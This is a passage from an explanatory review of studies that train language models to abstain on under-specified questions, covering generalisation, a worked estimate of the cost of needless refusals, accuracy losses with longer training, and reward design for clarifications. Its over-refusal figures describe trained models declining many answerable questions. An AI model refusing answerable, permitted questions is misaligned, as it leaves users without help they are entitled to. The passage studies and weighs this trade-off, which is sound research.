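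### New questions and needless refusals

None of these studies shows clearly how well models trained to abstain do so on unfamiliar questions. Gu and colleagues trained models on Fan and colleagues' mostly mathematical problems and tested them on history, science and medicine as well. But their reported averages combine these subjects with problems like those used in training, so the gain in medicine could be much smaller than the overall gain.

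Tsvilodub and colleagues tested their models on new questions from the same two benchmarks used for training, with the same prompt warning that information might be missing. Accuracy held up on five other reasoning benchmarks, which suggests that the training did little general damage, but those results do not show whether the models recognise new kinds of missing information. The trained models in all three studies are also small, with at most 30 billion parameters.

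Over-abstention may matter more in ordinary use than in these tests because most real questions may be answerable. About 60% of Tsvilodub and colleagues' training questions were unanswerable. Suppose that only 5% of users' questions are under-specified and that the DeepSeek model behaves as it did in Gu and colleagues' tests. Out of 1,000 questions, 50 are under-specified. The untrained model abstains on about 9 of these and the trained Judge-Then-Solve model on about 44, so training prevents about 35 unsupported answers. But the trained model also declines about 72 of the 950 answerable questions. Training is therefore worthwhile only if an unsupported answer does more than about twice as much harm as a needless refusal, which is likely when users ask about drug doses but doubtful when they ask about homework.

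More training can further reduce accuracy on answerable questions. On grade-school problems, the SURE version of Phi-4-mini answered 92% of answerable questions correctly after 100 training steps but 73% after 200, while its abstention rate rose from 74% to 79%. The other two 4-billion-parameter models also lost about 20 points between an early version and the final one. These losses are hard to reconcile with the reported average loss of 3 points, so the early and final scores may come from different tests. If the scores are comparable, stopping earlier would have produced more useful models.

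The harm from a needless refusal also depends on what the reply contains. Song and colleagues' reward recognised only the exact words "I don't know", so a model gained nothing by naming the missing fact. Zhai, Liang and Kang, in *Abstain-R1* (2026), object that existing methods either train generic refusals or encourage clarifications without checking that they correctly identify what is missing. Their reward also depends on the clarification. "I don't know" gives James nothing to correct, but if a model wrongly says that the length of his sprints is missing, he can point to the 60 metres in his question.
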